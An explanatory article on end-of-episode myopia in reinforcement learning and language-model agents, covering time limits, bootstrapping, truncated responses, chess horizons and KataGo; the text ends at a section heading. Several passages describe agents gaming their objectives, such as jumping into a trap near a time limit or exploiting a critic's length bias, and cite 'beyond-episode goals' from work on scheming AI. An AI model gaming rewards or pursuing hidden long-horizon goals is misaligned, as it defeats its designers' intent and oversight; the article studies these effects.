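# AI agents that give no weight to what happens after their episode ends

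## What an episode is and why nothing after it counts

An AI agent with end-of-episode myopia chooses its actions as if nothing after the end of its current run, or episode, mattered. An episode might be a game of chess, a simulated year in charge of a shop, or a programming task that finishes when a checker marks it done. Developers train and score many agents on episodes like these and total the score when the episode ends, so damage that appears later doesn't lower the score. Some researchers want agents to ignore whatever comes after their own task, and regard this as a safety property.

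The term "episode" comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system improves at a task by acting, receiving a numerical score and adjusting its behavior.

### Agents, rewards and returns

In the usual description (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), an agent interacts with an environment by taking an action at each step and getting an observation back. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. Each step also brings a reward, which is a single number, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

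*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 each time its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Those rewards define the whole task, so the robot's total would stay the same if it also scuffed the floor.

Some activities fall naturally into separate runs, called episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. When an episode ends, the environment returns to a starting position, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one finished. Other activities, like controlling a factory process, continue without a natural end. Often the designer can choose whether to divide a task into episodes. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a cart that must keep a hinged pole upright. The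 designer can treat each attempt as an episode and give a reward of 1 for each step without a fall, or treat all the attempts as one endless task and give a reward of -1 for each fall. Either way, the best policy keeps the pole up as long as possible, but only the episodic version has a point after which nothing counts.

Training pushes the policy toward a higher return, which is the sum of rewards from the current step to the end of the episode. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, write it like this:

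$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $R_{t+k+1}$ is the reward that arrives $k+1$ steps from now. The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks rewards more the further off they are. If three rewards of 1 are still to come, the return is 3 when $\gamma = 1$ and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71, when $\gamma = 0.9$. The upper limit of the sum matters most for this subject, because the last reward the sum includes is $R_T$, and it has no term for anything at $T+1$ or later, whatever the value of $\gamma$.

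Theorists often use an equivalent description in which time never stops. The episode ends in a terminal state, which leads only to itself and gives zero reward forever. A run with rewards 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, ..., and the sum is still 3. The zeros are an accounting convention, so a trading program's terminal state gives zero reward even if its positions collapse the next morning.

Giving zero value to everything after an episode can still lead an agent to seek or avoid the end, depending on how the rewards before it compare with zero. De Asis and colleagues point out that subtracting a large enough constant from every reward in an episodic task makes it best to finish as quickly as possible, while adding a large enough constant makes it best to prolong the episode.

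Current language-model agents are trained in the same way. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, train agents for search, tool use and automation with a single reward when the interaction terminates. They use $\gamma = 1$ and set every value after termination to zero. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a similar setup, in which the agent has at most $T$ turns and a verifier scores the result at the end. The return has no term for a bug that surfaces a week later.

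### A shortcut that pays

Suppose an agent can finish its task in two ways. A shortcut earns 10 during the episode but causes a loss of 50 after it ends. A careful route earns 9 and causes no loss. The shortcut's total is −40 and the careful route's is 9, but an agent that maximizes only its episode return picks the shortcut because 10 is more than 9.

Two other kinds of short-sightedness can produce the same choice, and it helps to keep them apart from this one. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ cares only about the very next reward, and would take the shortcut even if the loss came one step later in the middle of the episode. Ordinary discounting, with $\gamma$ somewhere between 0 and 1, fades the future gradually. How far ahead consequences can affect the quantity being maximised is the horizon, and in a task with no end, as *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm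 for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. For $\gamma = 0.99$ that makes 100. The weights look like this:

| Reward arrives after | Next step only (γ = 0) | Discounting, no end (γ = 0.99) | Episode with 10 steps left (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 steps | 0 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 11 steps | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 100 steps | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |

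The agent in the last column gives equal weight to all ten steps of its episode and none to anything later, so it ignores a loss even one step after the end. In a task that never ends, the discounting agent weighs a loss $d$ steps after the payoff as $50 \times 0.99^d$ against a gain of 1, so it refuses the shortcut until $d$ reaches 390.

A discounting agent weights future rewards by the same schedule at every step, while an agent in a fixed-length episode has a horizon that shrinks as the end approaches. The best policy in a fixed-length task therefore generally depends on the time, and the same agent can be careful early in the episode and reckless near its end.

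Discounting can also be read as a constant chance of ending. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process that has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of stopping at each step, whatever happens in it. The chance that it is still running after $k$ steps is $\gamma^k$, which is the discount weight. For a plant with hourly time steps and a 70% chance of lasting twenty years, $\gamma$ is about 0.999998. Every later step keeps some weight when the end could come at any time, whereas steps after a fixed end have none.

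### Three reasons for ignoring what follows

When an agent takes the shortcut, there are three possible explanations, and a single choice does not reveal which of them is right.

One reason nothing after an episode counts is that the objective gives later events no weight. The world carries on, and the agent may even have information about what happens then, but none of it enters the return. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) describes this case and adds that such an agent could learn to take more risks as the time limit approaches. In the paper's smallest example, an agent can wait for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a penalty of 1 at every step from then on. An agent that receives the remaining time as input can learn to wait until the last moment and then jump.

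Another explanation is that the simulated world stops, so there are no later events to weigh. Pardo and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot to get as far forward as it could in 300 time steps, an arbitrary limit set by the experimenters. When the robot's input included the time left, it learned to hurl itself forward just before the cut-off. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but the simulation ended first.

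Finally, the agent may believe that nothing follows, where "belief" means only the information on which its choice depends. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on agents that value only the present, uses a thought experiment to show that a change in belief can change an agent's choice even when its objective stays fixed. Pressing a button earns an agent 1 now but takes 10 from every agent at a time step later than 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 presses the button, but one that puts more than a 10% chance on being past step 1,000 does not, because its expected loss is then greater than 1. Both agents care only about their own step, and they differ only in their information about which step that is.

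We can separate these explanations by changing only what happens after the episode, keeping the agent's position, options and rewards up to the end the same. In one version the world stops at the end of the episode, and the agent knows it. In the other the world continues and the loss of 50 occurs, and the agent knows this too, but the lois doesn't count towards its score. An agent that takes the shortcut in both versions gives later events no weight. If it switches to the careful route in the second version, it does weigh later events, and it originally chose the shortcut either because nothing followed the episode or because it mistakenly believed nothing did. We can tell which by running the original environment past the end of the episode and checking whether a loss occurs. If there is no loss, the agent was right and the shortcut did no harm. If there is one, the agent had the wrong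 information, and correcting it should be enough to change its choice.

This works best on agents that can take in a description of their circumstances. Nobody can tell a small gridworld learner what will happen after its last move, so the experimenter has to vary the aftermath during training. But if the world always stopped in training, the agent never received reward from the aftermath, and it may keep taking the shortcut in a world that continues. It would then be giving no weight to later events because its training never included any.

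Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran a similar test in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always raises the reward at the current step by half a point and lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. They set the discount factor $\gamma = 0$, so a truly myopic learner would defect, and their plain policy-gradient learners did. When they added population-based training, an outer loop that replaces the worst performers with copies of the best, the agents often learned to cooperate, giving up reward now for more at the next step. Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

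The researchers then rotated the learners through parallel copies of the environment, so that the gain or loss at the next step fell to a different learner. Cooperation dropped to near the level of the plain learners, even though the payoffs stayed the same. In one configuration with small populations, it still reached 20%. Setting $\gamma$ to zero therefore does not by itself produce a myopic agent, and to tell whether an agent is myopic, one has to look at how it behaves when the later consequences change.

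The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws the same distinction more generally in *Two concepts of an "episode"*. Designers pick a natural-seeming unit, such as a game or a conversation, and call it the episode, but the span over which training directly pressures a model to optimise may be longer. Even if they measure that span correctly, an objective that ignores later events allows the trained model to be indifferent to them but does not guarantee it. If training rewards gold coins collected within ten minutes, a model could still acquire the goal of collecting gold coins over all time, since that goal may earn just as much reward within the ten minutes. *Scheming AIs* (2023), the report that includes this discussion, calls such goals "beyond-episode goals".

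### Putting a value on the final state

If the designer wants the careful route, the simplest repair is to include the later loss in the score with some weight $w$. The shortcut then scores $10 - 50w$ and the careful route still scores 9, so the agent switches to the careful route once $w$ exceeds 0.02. This small weight is enough because the loss is much larger than the single point the shortcut gains. In general, the weight has to exceed the shortcut's advantage inside the episode divided by the expected extra loss after it. If the shortcut were better by 5 points instead of 1, $w$ would have to exceed 0.1. The threshold would also be 0.1 if the shortcut were better by 1 point but caused the loss only one time in five.

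Usually nobody can wait for the loss to arrive before scoring the episode. The designer has to judge it in advance, from the condition in which the agent leaves the world. This is terminal-state valuation, and its general form is

$$G_0 + \gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$$

where $G_0$ is the return of the whole episode, $s_T$ is its final state, and $\Phi$ (phi) is the value the designer places on that state. In the example, with $\gamma = 1$, $\Phi$ is $-50w$ after the shortcut and 0 after the careful route. The state $s_T$ has to describe the world as the agent left it. The textbook convention folds all endings into one terminal state, and a $\Phi$ that saw only that single state would give ruin and good order the same number.

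The extra term also appears elsewhere in reinforcement learning, mostly as a nuisance. Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains a standard version in which every move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ earns an additional $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Over an episode, the values of the states in between cancel because each is added once and subtracted once, leaving $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The policy can't influence the starting state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't affect its choices. In an endless task with $\gamma$ below 1 and a bounded $\Phi$, the other term goes to zero.

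When an episode stops at $T$, the term containing the final state's potential, $\Phi(s_T)$, remains, and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies it as the term that can alter the best policy. Researchers who want to keep the best policy unchanged therefore set $\Phi$ to zero at terminal states. Terminal-state valuation keeps the term because it changes the policy. However, errors in $\Phi$ then change the policy too, and if $\Phi$ leaves out the damage in the example, the agent goes back to choosing the shortcut.

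Proposed remedies for end-of-episode myopia fall into three families:

- Longer or hidden horizons move the end further away, or keep the agent from knowing when it will come, so that more of the aftermath falls, or might fall, inside the episode.
- A value on the final state leaves the end where it is and charges the agent for the condition in which it leaves things.
- Restored continuation treats the end as an interruption and credits the agent with what would have followed, either by letting the run go on or by bootstrapping, which means using an estimate of a state's future value in place of rewards that nobody observed.

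Bootstrapping is the general form above with $\Phi(s_T)$ set to the return the agent could expect if it continued from $s_T$. Pardo and colleagues use it to train agents on short episodes for tasks that have no natural end. However, the estimate includes only those later effects that the reward measures. If the loss of 50 falls on someone whose losses the reward doesn't count, the estimate omits it too.

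## A gridworld agent under a time limit

The standard way programmers handle the end of an episode comes from Pardo and colleagues, whose agent learned to wait and then jump into a trap at the last moment. Control theorists already knew that an agent with a deadline needs to know how much time is left, and Harada showed this for reinforcement learning in 1997. But Pardo and colleagues found that most later researchers had overlooked it, even when designing popular benchmarks.

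"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" distinguishes two cases that most code handled the same way. In the first, the time limit is part of the task, and the agent should do as well as it can before time runs out. In the second, the task has no natural end, and the experimenter cuts it into short runs only to show the agent a wider variety of situations.

### Three learners on one grid

The Two-Goal Gridworld is a board with a goal worth 50 points in the top-right corner and one worth 20 in the bottom-left. The agent loses 1 point for each move and nothing for staying in place. It starts on a random square, and the episode ends after three steps or as soon as it reaches a goal.

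Pardo and colleagues trained three versions of Q-learning on this board, all with random actions during training and a discount factor of 0.99. They differed in how they handled the time limit:

- The standard learner has no clock and treats the time limit as a real ending. It always heads for the closest goal, even when it has too few steps left to get there.
- The time-aware learner keeps a separate table of values for each step of the episode. It heads for the closest goal if it can arrive in time, and otherwise stays put, because a move that can't lead to a goal only costs it 1.
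- The third learner has no clock either, but it treats the time limit as an interruption. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. This learner always heads for the goal worth 50, even from squares more than three moves away.

After each move, Q-learning shifts its estimate toward a target $y$, which depends on the reward $r$ and the estimated value $v(s')$ of the square the agent has just reached:

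$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at an ending} \\ r + \gamma v(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When time runs out, the standard and time-aware learners use the first line, while the bootstrapping learner uses the second. The bootstrapping learner uses the first line only when it reaches a goal.

Suppose the agent is two moves from the 50 goal and moves to the square next to it. That square has a value of 49, since the next move gives −1 for the step and 50 for reaching the goal. If time runs out as the agent arrives and the learner treats the limit as an ending, the target for the first move is −1. If time remains, or if the learner bootstraps at the limit, the target is −1 + 0.99 × 49, or 47.51.

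Both numbers are correct for an agent with a deadline, but they apply at different times. The time-aware learner stores them in separate tables. The standard learner has only one entry for the square, and because episodes last three steps, its target is −1 about a third of the time and 47.51 the rest. Its estimate settles at 31.34, which isn't the square's value at any moment. This problem is called state aliasing, and it occurs here because the learner can't distinguish two states that differ only in the time remaining.

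Repeating the calculation for squares further from the 50 goal, and leaving the other goal aside, gives these values:

| Moves to the 50 goal | Standard | Time-aware, 3 steps left | Time-aware, 1 step left | Bootstrapping at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 0 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 44.6 |

In the last row, the standard learner gives a value of 12 to a square from which no three-step episode can reach the goal. Value has spread there from squares nearer the goal, which is why the agent sets off on trips it can't finish. The bootstrapping learner gives the same square a value of 44.6, which is correct if the run would continue past the time limit. It has never made a four-move trip, but it can combine single moves from different episodes into one.

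The time-aware learner shows most clearly the effect of giving no weight to what happens after the episode, because its input includes the time remaining. The standard learner also treats the time limit as final, but without that input it can't adjust its behavior well as the limit approaches.

### More risk as the limit approaches

Pardo and colleagues thought an agent might take more risks near a time limit, and another of their tasks, Queue of Cars, shows why. The agent drives a car stuck in a slow queue, nine slots from an exit, and earns a reward of 1 only if it reaches the exit in time. Staying in the queue is safe and has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward, but also a 10% chance of causing a collision that ends the episode.

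Suppose the car is one slot from the exit. Overtaking succeeds 80% of the time, causes a collision 10% of the time, and otherwise leaves the car where it is. Waiting succeeds 50% of the time and otherwise leaves the car where it is. With one step left, overtaking is better. With two steps left, the agent can wait first and overtake only if it has to, which succeeds 90% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8). Overtaking straight away succeeds 88% of the time (0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8), so waiting first is better. The best choice switches from safe to dangerous on the last step, though the road and the odds of a collision haven't changed.

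An agent that collides loses only the reward it could still have earned, because the score includes no other penalty for a crash. That reward shrinks as time runs out. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this task with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm. When given the remaining time as an input, the agent learned to adjust its risk-taking to the time and distance left.

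Hiding the clock would help in the task with the trap. An agent that can't tell the first step from the last can't time its jump, so the best it can do is stay where it is. In Queue of Cars, however, agents without a clock settled on various fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous driving, depending on the random seed at the start of training. Pardo and colleagues also note that an agent may be able to infer the time from other observations, such as how far it has traveled. A designer who hides the clock has to hide those clues as well.

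### Robots trained on short runs

Pardo and colleagues also tested both ideas on simulated robots. PPO trains a policy and a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come. They could change how much further reward the critic's estimates assumed at the end of a run. They present most of the results as learning curves.

"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" compared PPO with and without a clock on 19 standard control tasks. The limit was 1,000 steps, except for Reacher, where it was 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two versions often improved at the same rate early on, and then the one without a clock leveled off, as on Walker2d and Humanoid. A robot that falls over early never reaches the time limit, so the conflicting targets appear only once it has learned to stay upright. With a discount factor of 1, the conflicts are larger, and performance without a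 clock often collapsed.

"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" also covers tasks with no natural end, using a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker trained on runs of 300 steps and tested on runs of up to a million. Agents that bootstrapped at the cut-off, counting the reward they expected after it, clearly beat standard PPO. One such hopper, trained on runs of only 200 steps, kept hopping for at least a million, or about two hours. The time-aware hopper instead threw itself forward just before step 300. Both hoppers learned from short runs, so a short training episode doesn't by itself make an agent reckless at the end.

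In another task, the agent pushes a cube to a target, and a new target appears each time the cube reaches one. Training runs lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, while test runs lasted 1,000. Here too, the agent that bootstrapped reached far more targets than the one that didn't.

Bootstrapping also helped agents that learn from a store of past experience. As an agent improves, it runs out of time in different places, so old records of timeouts become misleading. In a gridworld with a 200-step limit, a larger store made standard Q-learning much worse, but the size of the store made almost no difference when the agent bootstrapped at the limit.

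### Terminated or truncated

This distinction is now built into the software that most researchers use. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes OpenAI Gym as the de facto standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated tasks. The Gymnasium library is Gym's maintained successor. In early versions of Gym, the environment returned a single signal, `done`, when an episode ended. A separate field recorded whether a time limit was the cause, but many programmers didn't know about it.

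The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" handled time limits correctly. DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. From version 0.26, Gym replaced `done` with two signals. `terminated` means that the task has ended, for instance because the robot fell over or reached its goal. `truncated` means that something outside the task stopped the run. The developers rejected alternatives that would have let old programs keep running, because users would then have had no reason to fix the error.

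The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the correction in one line of code. The old target multiplied the value of the next state by $(1 - \text{done})$, which set it to zero whenever an episode ended. The new target multiplies it by $(1 - \text{terminated})$, which keeps the value when a time limit cuts the episode off. But if the limit is part of the task, it counts as termination, and the agent should be able to observe the time remaining.

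The designer has to choose which kind of limit a task has, because the software can't determine it. A hopper that stops after 300 steps has terminated if the task is to get as far as possible in 300 steps, and has been cut off if the task is to keep hopping.

### When a language model runs out of tokens

Developers who train language models face the same choice when a response reaches its maximum length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The reward often depends only on the final answer, which a response that stops halfway doesn't contain.

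*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal, sometimes with more than 300 tool calls. Each attempt runs until the task is complete or the agent reaches its limits. A verifier then counts how many checks the resulting work passes, and that count becomes the reward at the last token. An attempt that runs out of time therefore gets credit only for the work it has finished. The system also starts more attempts than it needs and cancels the slowest, so some long attempts never enter the training data. Ren and colleagues' formal description of agent training includes any remaining budget of turns or tokens in the history given to the policy, which makes their agent time-aware.

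Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO has no critic to estimate $v(s')$, so developers can't add that value when a response reaches the limit and have to handle the cutoff another way.

The usual approach is to score a cut-off response as a failure. *DAPO* (2025), a report on training a model for competition mathematics, objects that this can punish sound reasoning just for being long. Masking cut-off responses, which means ignoring them during training, raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 30% to 36%. Another change raised it to 38%, and adding a gradual length penalty raised it to 41%. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at 20,480.

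The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), by contrast, favors scoring cut-off responses as failures over masking them. After trying both, it found that scoring them as failures made the model use tokens more efficiently and didn't stop it from improving in later stages of training, when responses could be longer. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), on coding models, supports masking only some cut-off responses. Masking all of them made performance rise quickly and then fall. Masking only those that met further conditions, such as not repeating themselves, gave steadier training and a better final result.

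These findings may conflict less than they seem to. A penalty teaches the model to finish in time but also discourages some good reasoning. Masking avoids this but removes the pressure to finish. Which effect matters more probably depends on how many of the cut-off responses were heading towards a correct answer, which neither method estimates.

Methods with a critic can bootstrap at the cut-off, and *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) applies this to language models. It lets a model write up to 24,000 tokens, but pauses after every 8,000 to update the policy. At a pause, it gives the next, unwritten state the same value as the last one, on the assumption that one more token would hardly change the chance of success. Unfinished responses continue in the next round, and the critic learns only from finished ones, whose outcomes are known. The trained model scored 62% on the same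 examination, and training took 60% less time than a comparable PPO run without pauses.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, go further and use a critic's estimate as the reward itself. They train a critic on problems with known answers, freeze it, and use it to score both finished and unfinished responses. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half of the responses were incomplete. The model still did better in validation than one trained with PPO and real answers under the same limit, and used 19% fewer GPU-hours.

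Even so, these critics only predict whether a response would have passed the check, not what happens to the person who relies on it.

*Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system for phone agents that brings some of a task's aftermath into the episode. A full reset of a phone takes several minutes, so the system usually just returns to the home screen between episodes. Changed files can carry over into the next task, and resetting the phone can't undo a social media post. For some tasks, the researchers therefore add a final phase in which the agent has to clean up, for example by deleting a file it created. In a test on eight tasks, four of which had a clean-up phase, the agent got better at cleaning up as training went on and did about as well on the main tasks as an agent trained with ordinary resets.

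### What it costs to look further ahead

Bootstrapping at a cut-off can be inaccurate because it relies on a value estimate for a situation the agent may never have acted in. In the Two-Goal Gridworld, random starting squares prevent this problem. If every episode began on the same square, the agent would reach squares three moves away only as time ran out. It would never act from them, so they would keep their initial values, and bootstrapping would spread those values to the rest of the board. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting positions for this reason. This is easy on a small board, but much harder when an episode would have to start halfway through a long programming task.

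Beechey and colleagues found a case where bootstrapping did worse. Some of their phone agents' runs stopped early because of outside problems such as system crashes, and in theory one should bootstrap in such cases. But agents learned faster and succeeded more often when the researchers treated these stops as real endings with a future value of zero. Rewards were rare and the critic was often wrong, and the researchers suggest that a predictable, pessimistic error may be safer than an unreliable estimate. This is one comparison in one system, but it shows that the textbook rule can fail when the critic is poor.

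A policy can also learn to exploit the critic's mistakes. Li and colleagues trained a critic that gave longer responses lower scores, even among responses to the same problem that were all correct or all incorrect. When they used its raw score as the reward, the model stopped reasoning and gave short answers. They had to correct for length and convert the score to pass or fail. The critic was also little better than chance at ranking attempts at the same problem from their opening tokens, and improved as it saw more of the reasoning. With an early cut-off, more of the outcome has to be estimated, and the critic's estimates are least reliable early on.

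The alternative is to make episodes longer so that they include more of the consequences, but this makes it harder to work out which actions earned the reward. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training in which each run ends with a single reward between 0 and 1. A policy-gradient method credits all $H$ actions in the run with that one number, including those that made no difference. The paper shows that the variance of the resulting update is at most $CH$, where $C$ limits how much a single action can contribute, so doubling the episode's length doubles the bound. If rewards arrive throughout the episode and add up, standard bounds grow with $H^3$ instead, so doubling the length multiplies them by eight.

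The noise scale, roughly the number of runs needed for the signal in an update to be as large as the noise, also grew with episode length in two simulated control tasks. Lengthening episodes from 5 steps to 200, a factor of 40, raised it from 13 to 533 on a pendulum task (about 41 times) and from 144 to 4,032 on a running robot (about 28 times). Both increases are close to the linear growth in the bound.

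The problem can be much worse when success requires every step to be right. For a simplified model of such tasks, *h1* (2025) proves that the number of runs needed per update grows exponentially with the length of the task. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a 10-step task succeeds 35% of the time and a 50-step task only 0.5%, so nearly every long run gets no reward. The two results differ because Wei and colleagues assume that the signal doesn't shrink as episodes get longer, and in *h1* it does. In the *h1* model, training on short tasks first and gradually lengthening them avoids the exponential growth.

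Long runs also take a lot of computing time to produce. In the terminal-agent experiments by Wei and colleagues, generating the runs took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time. Yang and colleagues report that a single batch of attempts takes hundreds of hours of sandbox time (a sandbox is the isolated computer on which an agent works). Their first training effort rewarded only complete success and never beat the model they started from, so they switched to a reward that counts the checks passed. Longer episodes also have a safety drawback, because they train agents to pursue results over longer spans.

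A critic can save some of this compute. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO on terminal tasks and found that PPO with 128 runs per update matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 runs per update, the two performed equally well and GRPO used 18 to 29% less compute. More runs average out the noise in GRPO's updates, but they can't remove a systematic error in PPO's critic. Relying on estimated value therefore makes most sense when runs are scarce, as they are when episodes are long.

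## Chess, Go and Civilization: games scored only on who wins

Chess programmers had to put a value on unfinished games long before anyone trained a language model. A classical chess program works through its own moves, the opponent's replies and its answers to those replies, but it has to stop somewhere. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so without shortcuts each further move multiplies the work by about 35. Go programmers later ran into a different problem, with programs that played only to win, regardless of the margin. These problems are no longer current, and programs have beaten the best human players at both games for years. But both problems are simple enough to work through in full, and they help with a more recent case, in which language models playing Civilization V decide whether to authorize nuclear weapons.

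### A loss just past the edge of the search

In 1973 the computer chess researcher Hans Berliner coined the term "horizon effect" for the mistakes a program makes because its search stops at a fixed depth. Sometimes the program misses a loss that comes one move beyond that depth. Worse, it can delay a loss it has already found until the loss falls outside its search.

Suppose a program looks four moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. Its bishop, worth three pawns, is trapped, and the opponent will capture it on the fourth move. Every ordinary continuation therefore scores −3. But the program can offer a pawn that the opponent must take. The offer and the capture take two moves, which delays the loss of the bishop to the sixth move, beyond the program's search, so the program scores this line as −1. It gives up the pawn and then loses the bishop anyway, for a total of −4. On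 its next turn the bishop's capture is four moves away again, and the program may give up a second pawn to delay it.

The program's goal covers the whole game, so this only resembles end-of-episode myopia. Losing the bishop hurts its chances of winning as soon as it happens. The program chooses badly because it wrongly assumes that nothing happens after the fourth move, and a deeper search would change its choice. Its horizon also moves forward with every turn, so unlike an agent whose episode has ended, it eventually suffers the consequences of its mistakes.

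One classic remedy is to apply terminal-state valuation to the search by evaluating the position where it stops. The simplest evaluation counts the pieces, and better ones include other factors, such as the king's safety. If the evaluation took off nearly three points for a trapped bishop, the line with the pawn sacrifice would score nearly −4, and the program would keep its pawn.

Evaluations are least reliable in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after the program's queen takes a defended pawn, the program counts itself one pawn ahead. The opponent then takes the queen, worth nine pawns, and the program is eight behind. Quiescence search, the other classic remedy, continues from unstable positions, mainly through captures and other forcing moves, and evaluates only once the position is quiet. Because it follows so few moves, it takes much less computation than searching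 every move more deeply. But it can still miss slow threats. Human players used to exploit this by playing quietly for a long-term advantage, such as a pawn that would become a queen many moves later.

### Winning at Go by half a point

In Go, players score a point for each place on the board that they occupy or surround at the end, and the second player usually gets 7.5 extra points to make up for moving second. Whoever has more points wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined search with a neural network that estimated the probability of winning from a given position, so a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty.

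If AlphaGo must choose between a safe move that wins 99% of the time, by about 1 point, and an ambitious move that wins 97% of the time, by about 20, its objective favors the safe move. It therefore tends to give up points once it is ahead. In May 2017 it won the first game of its match against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin.

Andy Okun, reporting from the event in Wuzhen, China, described AlphaGo's "tendency to play slowly when ahead". Professional players suggested that this tendency explained a warning from DeepMind's David Silver, who had discussed the program's strength in handicap stones (free moves at the start for the weaker player) but said the numbers might not apply to games against humans. The players reasoned that an AlphaGo with a three-stone head start might give its opponent plenty of chances to catch up.

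Giving up points did not hurt AlphaGo at its own task, because points had no value in its objective and no consequences after the game. But it made AlphaGo's moves less useful to people who wanted to learn from them. If several moves all win about 99% of the time, a program that considers only who wins gives little guidance on which is worth the most points.

### KataGo's score term

KataGo, an open-source Go program, addresses this by giving some weight to the margin. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains that the aim was to make the program more useful for analyzing human games and for playing with handicaps. KataGo's search maximizes the expected value of

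$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c \cdot \frac{2}{\pi} \arctan\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

where $x$ is the final margin in points. The first part is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second part, $b$ is the width of the board (19 on a full-sized one), $x_0$ is the margin that the network predicts at the start of each search, and $c$ sets how much the score matters. Wu used $c = 0.5$ for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that.

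In the first part, a certain win is worth 2 more than a certain loss, so each percentage point of winning probability is worth 0.02. With $c = 0.4$ on a full-sized board, finishing one point above the predicted margin adds about 0.013, as much as two-thirds of a percentage point of winning probability. Finishing ten points above it adds 0.12, or about six percentage points.

Suppose KataGo is choosing between the safe and the ambitious move, and the predicted margin is 10 points. If we treat the final margins as exact, the safe move is worth 0.98 − 0.11 = 0.87 and the ambitious one 0.94 + 0.12 = 1.06, so KataGo chooses the ambitious move. In practice it averages over a range of possible margins, which reduces the difference.

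The arctangent curve flattens far from $x_0$, so the score term stays between −0.4 and 0.4. No margin can make a certain loss better than a certain win, and the program gains little by gambling on an unlikely but huge margin. Resetting $x_0$ before each search keeps the program on the steep part of the curve. If $x_0$ stayed at zero, an extra point would be worth only about a tenth as much with a 60-point lead as in an even game.

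The score term also gave KataGo something to learn from once a game was nearly decided, so Wu had it play training games to the end, using less search at that stage. Some earlier programs resigned when they were clearly losing. The network also learns to predict the final margin and who will own each point on the board. Without those predictions, it took about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength.

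Wu didn't test the score term separately, so we don't know how much it lowers KataGo's win rate. Even with the term, KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, a strong program from Facebook, after about a fiftieth as much training computation.

This repair suits Go because the game's rules, unlike those of some other games, already provide a good measure of the final position. The score term adds up the same points that decide the winner.

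### Language models in Civilization V

In the game Civilization V, each player builds a civilization over hundreds of turns and can win through conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models compete in 307 eight-player games. Each turn, a model reads a report on the state of the game, then chooses technologies and policies, adjusts its attitude to other players, and sets 34 weights for priorities such as attack, expansion and gold. The game's built-in AI moves the units.

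A game that lasts hundreds of turns produces only one winner, so the result is a poor measure of how well everyone played. Chen and colleagues therefore trained statistical models to estimate each player's chance of winning at every turn. They also tried the game's own score, but it predicted the winner well only when that player won by conquest. Players who win in other ways often don't have the highest score.

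This makes it hard to copy KataGo's fix. If a designer added Civilization's score to the goal, the agent would probably favor conquest. The estimated chance of winning is a better measure of progress, but it doesn't help with side effects. It reflects population and happiness only as far as they help predict who wins. If destroying a city no longer affects who wins, the estimate doesn't change.

### Replaying 130 tense moments

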